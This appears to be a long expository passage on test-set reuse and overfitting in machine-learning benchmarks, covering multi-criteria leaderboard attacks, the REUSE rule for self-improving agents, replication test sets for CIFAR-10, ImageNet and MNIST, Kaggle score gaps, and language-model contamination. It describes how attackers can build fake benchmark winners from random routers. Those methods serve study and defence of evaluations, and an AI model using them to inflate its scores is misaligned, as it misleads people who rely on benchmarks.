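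A private test set is reliable for only one round of a competition, because later participants can learn from the final scores once the organisers publish them. *Dive into Deep Learning* therefore recommends that organisers of repeated competitions keep several test sets in reserve and turn the old test set into a validation set after each round.

### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder works because a single best score can improve only a limited number of times. Many language model benchmarks, however, report scores on several tasks, and users weight the tasks differently, so different models can be best for different users. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies this case.

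Suppose developers submit three models in turn, with error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. If models are ranked only by average error, the second model sets a record and the third does not. If users can also rank the models by the second task alone, the third model sets a record too, and its developers learn something about the test set that they would not have learned from a single ranking. The number of models that can each be clearly the best under some weighting of the tasks grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

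Allouah and Duchi proved that the required size of the test set depends on the number of criteria when a leaderboard must report the best score so far under any weighting of them that a user requests. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of test examples needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does for the Ladder. It rises exponentially as criteria are added, until it reaches the √k needed for general adaptive questions. This takes only on the order of log k criteria. Just as many examples are needed if the leaderboard names the winner but publishes no scores. Far fewer are needed if users may rank by only one criterion at a time, because it then takes about k criteria to reach √k.

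They also give a protective algorithm, the Frontier Ladder. It stores a model's scores, with added noise, only if the model clearly improves on all earlier ones under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria. The test set it needs is close to the smallest possible, but even the smallest possible is large when there are many criteria.

To see whether the problem can arise on real benchmarks, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four of them, each with five to ten criteria. They picked two language models and built thousands of "routers", which send each question to one model or the other at random. Each router serves as a random labelling, and they could compute its score from the stored answers. They then used the feedback to select promising routers and combined these by majority vote into a final one.

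The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it was the highest so far. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table shows how often the final router was a false winner, meaning it ranked first against the genuine models on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones. Each figure comes from 250 trials.

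| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The single-score feedback resembled the Ladder but had no minimum step, so the attacker also learned of records set by tiny margins, which helps explain the poor single-score figures. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% with a single score but was still 66.8% with several criteria.

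The attack shows that these benchmarks are vulnerable. Many real leaderboards publish more than the attacker saw, since they list every model's score on every task. But ordinary developers don't submit thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary model development. Answering that would require tracing which comparisons guided the design of later models and testing those models on fresh questions.

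### REUSE, a rule for self-improving agents

Some systems now carry out the whole cycle of changing a model and scoring it without a person. In a self-improving agent, a language model proposes changes to a program, and the agent keeps those that score better on a fixed evaluation set. It may go through hundreds of rounds with the same examples. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule called REUSE for deciding which changes to keep. Its inputs are the hidden evaluation set, the current system, up to K candidate replacements in each round, and an error level α, such as 5%. In each round, REUSE does the following:

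1. Compare every candidate with the current system by a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one of the two gets right.
2. If any candidates are significantly better, promote the one of them with the largest gain.
3. Tell the language model which candidate won, or that none did, and nothing else.

Because the language model sees only these decisions, it is possible to count everything that it could have learned. If p promotions have occurred before round t, they can have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. REUSE divides the error level among all these histories. Each comparison gets

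δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

and the test in step 1 uses a fixed part of δ. (The rest goes into a lower limit on the total improvement.) With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the whole run is then a real improvement on the population.

The standard of proof rises quickly. With α = 5%, eight candidates a round and half of δ for the test, a candidate that differs from the current system on 400 examples has to win about 233 of them in the first round. In round 100, after three promotions, it has to win about 281.

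Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a table of forest data, where the task is to recognise one type of tree cover. Over 200 rounds, a small language model proposed changes to an ordinary classification program that initially did not use deep learning. They ran each method thirty times with 2,000 evaluation examples and thirty times with 10,000, and measured the real gains on 50,000 other examples. A promotion counted as false if the new system did no better than the old one on those 50,000 examples. The simplest alternative promotes the candidate with the largest gain, however small. "Elite" keeps a population of good systems instead of one. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style rule divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons.

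| Method | Promotions per run (2,000 / 10,000 examples) | False promotions in 30 runs | Final gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 | 7.04 / 7.19 |
| Elite | 14.3 / 13.7 | 89 / 59 | 6.72 / 6.85 |
| PACE-style | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 | 6.45 / 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 | 2.35 / 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 | 7.02 / 7.19 |

REUSE made no false promotions, while up to 20.7% of the other methods' promotions were false. Yet always promoting the largest gain produced final systems that were just as good, presumably because most false promotions did little harm and later real improvements made up for them. REUSE did make the scores more trustworthy. With 2,000 examples, the evaluation set overstated the final gain by 0.05 points with REUSE, and by 0.43 points when the agent always took the largest gain.

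REUSE's large lead over the Bonferroni-style rule on 2,000 examples is harder to explain. With eight candidates and a 5% error level, REUSE requires stronger evidence than that rule after its first promotion, so its thresholds alone can't account for the difference. Sun and colleagues mention that an agent can use separate development data to pick one candidate before the test, which makes K equal to 1 and the thresholds less strict. This may matter more than how the error level is divided.

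The guarantee also depends on keeping the evaluation results secret for the whole run. If a developer looks at the examples a rejected candidate got wrong and adjusts the agent accordingly, the agent gains information that the formula does not account for.

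## What fresh test sets have shown

To find out how much ordinary research, as opposed to a deliberate attack, has inflated scores on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, researchers need labelled examples that were not used in that research. They can then retest the published models on these examples and see how much accuracy falls.

### Three parts of an accuracy drop

A fall in accuracy isn't necessarily inflation, because the new examples may simply be harder. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built replication test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which means that they repeated the procedure behind the original test images to get new ones. They divide the drop in a model's score into three parts:

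old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the old score minus the model's population accuracy on the original source of images. It consists of the inflation plus ordinary chance. The distribution gap is the population accuracy on the original source minus that on the new source, which is positive if the new images are harder. The sampling error is the population accuracy on the new source minus the new score. The new images can't have influenced a model that already existed, so this error is due only to chance, and the usual standard error describes it.

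Suppose a network scores 95% on the old test set and 90% on the new one, and its population accuracy is 94.8% on the old source and 90.3% on the new. The five-point drop then consists of an adaptivity gap of 0.2 points, a distribution gap of 4.5 and a sampling error of 0.3. In practice, researchers know only the two scores and the likely size of the sampling error. They can't divide the rest of the drop between the two gaps by testing one network, so Recht and colleagues compared many networks of different ages and accuracies.

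### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The photographs in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and collected unused pictures from the 25 most common keywords of each class, in the same proportions as the original. One researcher took the role of the students who had labelled the original dataset and picked about 9,000 candidates. A second threw out the unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates, they had the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1. They didn't run any classifier on the images until the set was finished.

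For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues recreated the validation set, since most papers report accuracy on it. They downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, viewed grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. The proportion of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy the image is to recognise. The workers also judged some of the original validation images without knowing which they were. This allowed the researchers to pick ten new photographs per class with about the same range of selection frequencies as the originals. These 10,000 images make up ImageNetV2.

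Every model did worse on the new images. The 34 models tested on CIFAR-10 lost 3 to 15 points, and the ImageNet models lost 11 to 14. With test sets of these sizes, chance can shift a score by about one point either way. But the rankings hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the best model stayed the best and no model moved more than four places. On ImageNet the leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model moved to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

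The new scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Across models, each additional point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 additional points on the new one. Recht and colleagues regard this as their main evidence against adaptive overfitting. The more accurate models lost the least accuracy on the new images. These are mostly the later models, which researchers developed after many more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost the most, and the slope would be below one.

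### Does a slope above one rule out overfitting?

Inflated scores from test-set reuse probably don't explain the whole drop in accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set. The weakest model, a method from before the deep-learning era, fell from 83.3% to 67.9%, while the strongest fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Reuse should inflate the scores of heavily tuned models most, so it would be odd if it had added 15 points to the old method's score and only three to that of a model produced by years of tuning.

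A slope above one is weaker evidence against a small amount of inflation, because a harder test set also produces such a slope by itself. Whether later models held up better depends on the scale used. In relative terms, the strongest model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's did not quite double.

A simple model that Recht and colleagues give as an illustration makes this precise. Every image has a difficulty τ, every network has a skill s, and the network gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the bell-curve function used for the majority vote. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

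accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²) )

Now make all the images harder by the same amount, so that μ rises and σ stays the same. The number inside Φ falls equally for every network. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, we get

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d

with a single d for all the networks. A network that is right 98% of the time finds few images near the limit of its skill, so it loses fewer points than a network that is right 85% of the time. The last column below is the new accuracy this formula gives for d = 0.45, a value chosen to fit the results.

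| CIFAR-10 model | Original test set | New test set | If all images were equally much harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 69.7 |

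A single number reproduces all but the last result to within a standard error. We should therefore expect a slope of roughly 1.7 without any adaptive overfitting, and evidence of overfitting would have to come from a lower slope.

The comparison can still detect moderate inflation. Suppose half a point of the best model's 98.4% were inflation and the other models had none. Its population accuracy on the old source would then be 97.9%, and it should have scored about 94.3% on the new images. It scored 95.5%, with a 95% interval from 94.5% to 96.4%, so half a point of extra inflation fits poorly. But 2,000 images are too few to rule out a tenth of a point, which is about what Fregonara and colleagues later measured for test-tuning on CIFAR-10.

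The ImageNet results fit a uniform increase in difficulty a little less well. If we choose the increase d to match AlexNet, a 2012 network that fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, the best original model should have scored 73.7% on the new images, but it scored 72.2%. The shortfall might reflect slight overfitting, or the difficulty of the new photographs might vary more, which in this model brings the networks' scores closer together.

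Recht and colleagues also point out that reuse could have inflated every score by the same amount without changing the ranking or the slope. They write that detecting this would probably require new test data from exactly the same source.

In a follow-up experiment, they divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts and held out each part in turn as a test set, training on the other four parts and the official test images. If tuning had fitted the networks to the official test images, their scores should have been lower on the held-out training images. A VGG network that scored 93.6% on the official test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts. The two other networks they tried scored slightly higher on all five parts than on the official test set. The same experiment with one ImageNet network also found no drop. Researchers often tune on validation images taken from the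 training set, so the held-out images weren't completely fresh. But an adaptivity gap of several points would very likely still have shown up.

### Why the new images were harder

If reuse explains little of the drop, the new images must be harder for the networks. Nobody has found an obvious reason why this would be so for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images that the models found hardest in both sets and did slightly better on the new ones. Retuning a VGG network's hyperparameters for the new test set raised its score only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

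In their first report on the dataset, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they also added half of the new images to the training set and tested on the other half. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to at most 85.4%, which they took as evidence that the two sources don't differ much. By 2019 they had also suggested that the network might have been unable to learn the difference. The test was weak because adding a thousand images made the training set only 2% larger.

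A second replication of CIFAR-10 suggests that test results may depend on who selects the images. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), CIFAR-10.2 also comes from Tiny Images, but different annotators filtered it. *Deephys* (2023) reports that performance on CIFAR-10.2 is about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10 and that it contains many mislabelled and difficult images.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues measured the effect of the filtering directly. They drew three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and changed only the rule for choosing images by selection frequency. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in their experiment.

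| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 |

So the choice of photographs can change accuracy by 14 points. Yet accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set. If selection frequency measures difficulty, this set should have been about as hard as the original.

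### The coins that only looked alike

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the match was not real. They explain the mistake with two piles of coins. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair coins. To find coins in pile B that behave like those in pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads all ten times, which about one in a thousand will do. The chosen coins have the same recorded flips as the rigged ones, but if they are flipped again, about half the flips will come up tails.

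Ten workers are only a sample, so if seven of them select a photograph, its true selection frequency, the proportion of all possible workers who would select it, may be higher or lower than 70%. Which is more likely depends on where the photograph came from. The Flickr pool was full of poor matches that few workers would select, so a high measured frequency for a new photograph was often an overestimate. The original validation images had already passed ImageNet's quality check, so a middling measured frequency was more often an underestimate. When Recht and colleagues paired old and new images with equal measured frequencies, the new ones were therefore harder on average, even though the individual measurements were unbiased.

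Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which the selection frequencies follow a convenient family of curves. If n workers judge each photograph, a share n/(n + c) of the matched set has the intended selection frequencies, and the remaining c/(n + c) looks like the unfiltered pool, where c depends on the shape of the curves. With c = 4, as in their illustration, 29% of the set looks like the unfiltered pool when ten workers judge each photograph, and 9% does when forty do.

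The original readings couldn't reveal this because they had been used to match the images. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new ones, with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original validation images and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 images, which had been two points ahead in the original readings. Both averages were higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues had screened their workers for reliability. They also found the bias in the older data. When they repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisier readings cause more bias.

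They then estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had had the same selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting the images by the new readings cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Even with forty workers, the readings were still somewhat noisy, which left some bias. A standard correction for this bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

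The correction also lowered the slope for the tested models from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). We can therefore no longer say that newer models gained more on fresh ImageNet images than on old ones. They gained about as much, which still gives no sign of inflation that grows with accuracy.

The remaining 3.6 points aren't all inflation either. Some workers select images more readily than others, and the statistical model doesn't account for this. The original images also had to pass two groups of workers, ImageNet's own and those who judged them years later, while the new photographs had to pass only the later group. If the two groups had slightly different ideas of what counts as, say, a throne, the original images would be clearer examples.

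### The lost MNIST digits

Recht and colleagues recommend that dataset makers hide an extra test set for several years, so that researchers can check for overfitting on data from the same source. The makers of MNIST had done something like this by accident. They prepared 60,000 test digits, released 10,000 and lost the rest. Yadav and Bottou recovered the other 50,000 by working out how the scanned digits had been cropped, shrunk and centred. They adjusted a program of their own until its output matched the MNIST training images almost pixel for pixel, then ran it on the missing test digits. They call the result QMNIST.

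The reconstruction itself makes practically no difference. A version of LeNet has an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on the reconstructed copies of the same digits. On the 50,000 digits that nobody had used, its error rate is 1.08%. All the models made more errors on those digits:

| Model, trained on MNIST | Error on official test set, % | Error on 50,000 unused digits, % | Difference, points |
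|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| LeNet | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Three networks combined | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Of the ten models with listed error rates, only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking. Choosing hyperparameters on the official test set also did little harm. For nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, the settings that worked best on the old digits also worked best on the new ones. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size changed from 700 units to 1,100, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 did about equally well.

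Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" is real but much less severe than people had feared. They attribute the stable rankings to the advantage of comparing models on the same digits. It is less certain whether reuse caused the higher error rates. The consistent increase across models isn't strong evidence that it did, because a slightly easy official test set would have helped all of them.

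A specific reason to suspect this is that just 48 Census Bureau employees wrote half of the official test set. Other employees, probably around 250, wrote the employees' digits among the 50,000, so if the 48 were unusually neat, the official test set is too easy. The students' digits don't have this problem, because those in the official set appear to be a random selection from the same 250 students who wrote the students' digits among the 50,000.

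The writers would have to differ quite a lot to explain the whole gap. LeNet makes 26 more errors per 10,000 digits on the unused set. If all the extra errors came from the employees' half, its error rate would have to be half a percentage point higher on the other employees than on the 48, although employees' digits are generally clean. Scoring the students' digits separately would help to settle the question, since a change of writers could not explain a difference there.

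The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new digit by a vote among the three most similar training digits. The number of neighbours is almost the only thing to tune, which leaves little room for overfitting the test set, yet the classifier's error rate rose by 0.24 percentage points, about as much as LeNet's. This suggests that easier digits in the original test set, or chance, produced at least part of the difference. Chance alone could explain the nearest-neighbour increase, which is only about 1.3 standard errors, whereas LeNet's is about 2.6.

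The share of the networks' losses that the nearest-neighbour result explains depends on how harder digits affect each model. If they add about the same number of errors for every model, the result explains most of the losses. If they raise every error rate by the same proportion, it explains much less, because the nearest-neighbour classifier made only 8% more errors, compared with 32% for LeNet and 43% for VGG-11. Even if reuse caused the whole difference, twenty-five years of it raised these models' error rates by less than half a percentage point.

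### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle usually splits a competition's test examples at random into public and private parts, so the two parts have no distribution gap. The difference between a submission's public and private scores therefore estimates the adaptivity gap directly. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared these scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

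"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" focuses on the 34 Kaggle competitions that ranked participants by plain accuracy. In all but one, the submissions' public and private scores were nearly equal. One competition, on predicting voting outcomes, received more than 35,000 submissions with no visible overfitting. Its public and private test sets each had about 249,000 examples, which makes overfitting less likely.

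Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of submissions. The leaders' public scores were about one point too high in a competition on predicting insurance purchases and about one point too low in one on recognising spoken words.

A more sensitive test did find irregularities. For each submission, it measured how often a random division of the test examples would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. In most of the largest competitions, more submissions had surprisingly large differences than chance would explain. These were most common in the top tenth and least common among each team's first submissions, as adaptive overfitting would produce. But with test sets this large, even a very small difference is statistically significant, and the calculation treats similar submissions as independent.

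In five of the 34 competitions, the average public score was well above the average private score. The worst case was a competition on recognising the surface under a robot, whose organisers confirmed that the public-private split wasn't random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had only 90 public examples, and two had only 100 and 209 private examples.

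Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers rather than as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because the difference shrank among the very best submissions. That is reasonable for the robot competition but more debatable for the small test sets, where theory predicts the most overfitting. The reassuring result therefore applies mainly to large test sets, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

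Kaggle is also a milder case than CIFAR-10, because of its hidden labels, submission limits and closing dates.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) compares public and private scores over a longer period. On average, a participant's private score differed from the public one by 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This figure doesn't measure how much overfitting there was, because it ignores the direction of the difference, so noise alone increases it. One very bad submission can also widen the range and make every difference look small.

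The largest differences in *Kaggle Chronicles* have other causes besides reuse. A competition on brain tumours had only about 310 samples, and its scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random submissions. Competitions on share prices and Walmart's sales took their private scores from a later period than their public ones. In the Walmart competition, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores. These teams had fitted their forecasts to the public scores, but they fell so far down the final ranking because sales did not rise in June as they had in earlier years.

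One competition entry shows how overfitting can arise on a small test set. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines a program that measures muscles in ultrasound pictures. The public score came from 103 pictures. The developers had kept some changes that improved this score by only about 0.003, although its standard error was probably between 0.005 and 0.008. Only the large improvements held up on the private pictures.

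### Newer evidence from language models

Later researchers still rely heavily on these 2019 studies. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its writers as "deeply surprised" that overfitting had not been a problem in practice, and Allouah and Duchi cite the same image replications and Kaggle results. Some fields have no comparable studies. *HARENA* (2026) deals with recognising people's activities from wearable sensors, where researchers commonly choose which parts of a model to keep using the same score they later report. Its writers know of no study that has measured the resulting overfitting.

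Most of the new checks concern language models, which have an additional problem called contamination. Their huge training sets may include the test questions and answers. A model can then score too high because it has memorised the test, even if nobody has used the score to choose between models. Contamination and adaptive overfitting can both cause accuracy to drop on a fresh test set, so the drop alone is not enough to distinguish them.

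*VeRA* (2026) reports results for 16 language models on new versions of existing benchmark questions. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, average accuracy fell by 7.08 points. It fell by about twice as much on the 2024 problems, which had been in circulation for longer. On a less widely used benchmark of similar difficulty, which served as a control, it fell by only 1.04 points. On another benchmark, 15 of the 16 models did slightly better on the new versions. The losses therefore seem to come from the models' familiarity with particular AIME problems and not from the rewriting.

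*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination that needs no new questions. It predicts a model's score on the 2025 AIME from its score on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. Models released after the 2025 competition could have been trained on its problems, so contamination should make them beat the prediction. They beat it slightly, but with 90 models the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The method would also miss contamination that raised both scores.

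These results concern the level of the scores, while *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) deals with the ranking. The researchers trained models on known amounts of leaked test data to find out how much contamination their method could detect, then applied it to 47 published models. Contamination had raised most of the scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed the order. A stable ranking therefore does not prove that the scores are right. Recht and colleagues could not rule out this kind of inflation for images.

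The pattern doesn't hold for every group of models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 20 benchmarks for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Some models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

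## Why reuse has done less harm than theory allows

A majority vote over 1,000 random labellings scores ten points above chance on 10,000 coin-flip labels. Researchers have surely scored more than 1,000 models on the MNIST test digits, yet the models that Yadav and Bottou retrained did less than half a point worse on digits that nobody had used. Part of the reason is that researchers don't attack their own test sets. But they do respond to test scores, and the worst-case formula applies to anyone who does, so something about the models, the data or the way researchers work must also limit the damage.

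### Two classifiers on the same digits

Yadav and Bottou's explanation is that researchers mostly use a test set to compare models, and comparisons stay reliable through much more reuse than individual scores do. Their argument uses the Bonferroni correction for repeated testing. If a researcher tests twenty useless changes at the 5% level, on average one will look like an improvement. The correction divides the error level by the number of tests, K, so each of the twenty has to pass at 0.25%. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5%.

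A classifier that mislabels 200 of 10,000 test digits has an error rate of 2%. If nobody has used the test set before, the 95% interval for the classifier's population error is about 2% ± 0.3%. After 50 experiments, the Bonferroni correction widens this to about 2% ± 0.5%. A second classifier's error rate of 1.7% would fall inside that interval, so we can't tell from the two scores alone which classifier is better.

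A paired comparison works like McNemar's test. Write n₁₂ for the number of digits that only the first classifier gets wrong and n₂₁ for the number that only the second gets wrong. If the classifiers are equally good, each of these digits is like a coin flip between them, so the difference n₁₂ − n₂₁ has a standard deviation of √(n₁₂ + n₂₁). The first classifier is significantly worse if

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ z √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

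where z is about 1.7 for a single comparison at the 5% level and rises slowly with K. In Yadav and Bottou's example, n₁₂ is 40 and n₂₁ is 10. The difference of 30 is 4.2 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 times, so it remains significant as one of up to 4,545 comparisons.

| Number of tests, K | Interval for the first classifier's error rate | Difference needed among the 50 digits |
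|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% ± 0.27 | 12 |
| 50 | 2% ± 0.46 | 22 |
| 4,545 | 2% ± 0.62 | 30 |

The inequality relies on a bell-curve approximation. An exact calculation with coin flips gives about 4,190 comparisons instead of 4,545, which makes no practical difference. The approximation matters more when the classifiers rarely disagree. Yadav and Bottou write that four additional errors in 10,000 are enough to call a classifier worse. Their inequality gives this result only if the other classifier makes no errors that the first one avoids, and even then, four coin flips would all go against the first classifier about 6% of the time.

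A more serious limit is that when researchers choose each new model based on earlier results, K has to include every comparison they could have made, a problem known as the garden of forking paths. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, a sequence of twelve already involves 4,095 possible comparisons, so in the worst case the example holds for only about twelve rounds of adaptive research. Pairing explains why a set of existing models keeps its order on new digits, but not why years of adaptive design did so little harm to the scores.

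### Models that make the same mistakes

Forty errors against ten is a convincing result partly because the two classifiers are both right or both wrong on the other 9,950 digits. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that this kind of agreement is common. They took 66 ImageNet models and measured the similarity of all 2,145 pairs, meaning the proportion of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, their similarity would be

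μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

For these models, that averages 0.62, but the measured average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

High similarity makes paired comparisons more precise. Two models with a similarity of 0.85 differ on 7,500 of the 50,000 validation images, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is √7,500 ≈ 87 images, or 0.17 percentage points. At a similarity of 0.62, the standard error would be 0.28 points.

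Similarity also reduces the inflation from reporting the best of many scores. For two models with the same accuracy p and similarity s, the shared proportion of the sampling variance is

ρ = 1 − (1 − s) / (2p(1 − p))

The 66 models had an average accuracy of 75.6%, which gives a ρ of about 0.59. Inflation is proportional to √(1 − ρ), so the best of many equally good models this similar would have about 36% less inflation than the best of the same number of independent models.

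Mania and colleagues also proved a bound that takes similarity into account. Hoeffding's inequality for k models adds up each model's chance of a large error, as if no two errors ever coincided. But similar models tend to get lucky or unlucky scores together, so Mania and colleagues group them around N reference models. Every model has to have a similarity of at least η with one reference that is at least as accurate and with another that is at most as accurate. If nobody used the test set to choose the models, then

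probability of an error above ε ≤ 2N e^(−nε²/2) + 2k e^(−(nε/4) ln(1 + ε/(4(1 − η))))

The first term covers the chance that a reference model's score is far off. The second covers the chance that some model's score strays from its reference's. This chance becomes small as η approaches 1, because the two scores can differ only through images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly.

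For 50,000 images, a similarity of 0.85 and an error of one point, the right-hand side of this formula exceeds 1 even for a handful of models, which makes the formula useless. Mania and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities numerically. The table shows how many models researchers could score on the ImageNet validation set with a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the population accuracy. The last column converts this number into rounds of adaptive research in which the researcher reacts only to whether each score is good or bad.

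| Assumption about the models | Models, chosen in advance | Adaptive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None about similarity | 257,397 | about 18 |
| Similarity of at least 0.85 | about 1 million | about 20 |
| Independent mistakes except on shared easy images | about 100 million | about 26 |

A fourfold increase in the number of models allows only two more adaptive rounds. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption in the last row isn't exactly true, because real models also share mistakes on hard images. They argue that this probably makes even more reuse possible.

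A stronger result applies to adaptive research. If few enough reference models cover everything the researcher might have trained, the number of scores that a test set can support is roughly squared. But this condition is hard to check, because nobody can observe the models that a researcher would have trained after seeing different scores.

The best available evidence comes from automated searches on CIFAR-10. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS, a program that uses earlier results to look for better network designs, and compared twenty randomly chosen designs from the search. Their average accuracy was 96.8%. On average, two designs were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images, compared with the 93.8% expected if their mistakes were independent. So an adaptive search can also produce models that make much the same mistakes. A bound that accounts for this similarity allowed about ten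 times as many models to be tested as the standard bound.

Two models with a similarity of 0.85 can still differ by up to 15 points in accuracy, so high similarity doesn't rule out progress. Mania and colleagues don't know why the models are so similar, or whether models are also this similar outside image classification.

### The number of classes

The majority-vote attack depends on small differences between the scores of random labellings. If 50,000 images belong to two equally common classes, a random labelling gets 25,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 112. With 1,000 classes, the average falls to 50 and the standard deviation to 7, so the attacker learns much less from each score.

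Feldman and colleagues proved a limit on what any attacker can gain who starts with no knowledge of the labels. For k scores on n images in m classes, and leaving out a constant, the inflation is at most

√( k ln n / (mn) )

as long as k is less than roughly n/m. To reach a given inflation, the attacker therefore needs a number of scores that grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their own weighted-vote attack gains only about √(k/n)/m, so it needs a number of scores that grows with the square of m. A follow-up paper, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), settles how much inflation is possible.

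An attacker on a real benchmark knows something about the labels, because good models already exist. Feldman and colleagues therefore ran their attack using 5,200 scores and the predictions of an ImageNet network with 75.1% accuracy. Using the predictions only as a guide to which labels were likely raised the score by 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident increased the gain to 1.44 points. Also limiting each image to the network's two most likely labels increased it to 3.0 points. By comparison, the simple majority vote would gain about ten points from 5,200 scores on 50,000 coin-flip labels.

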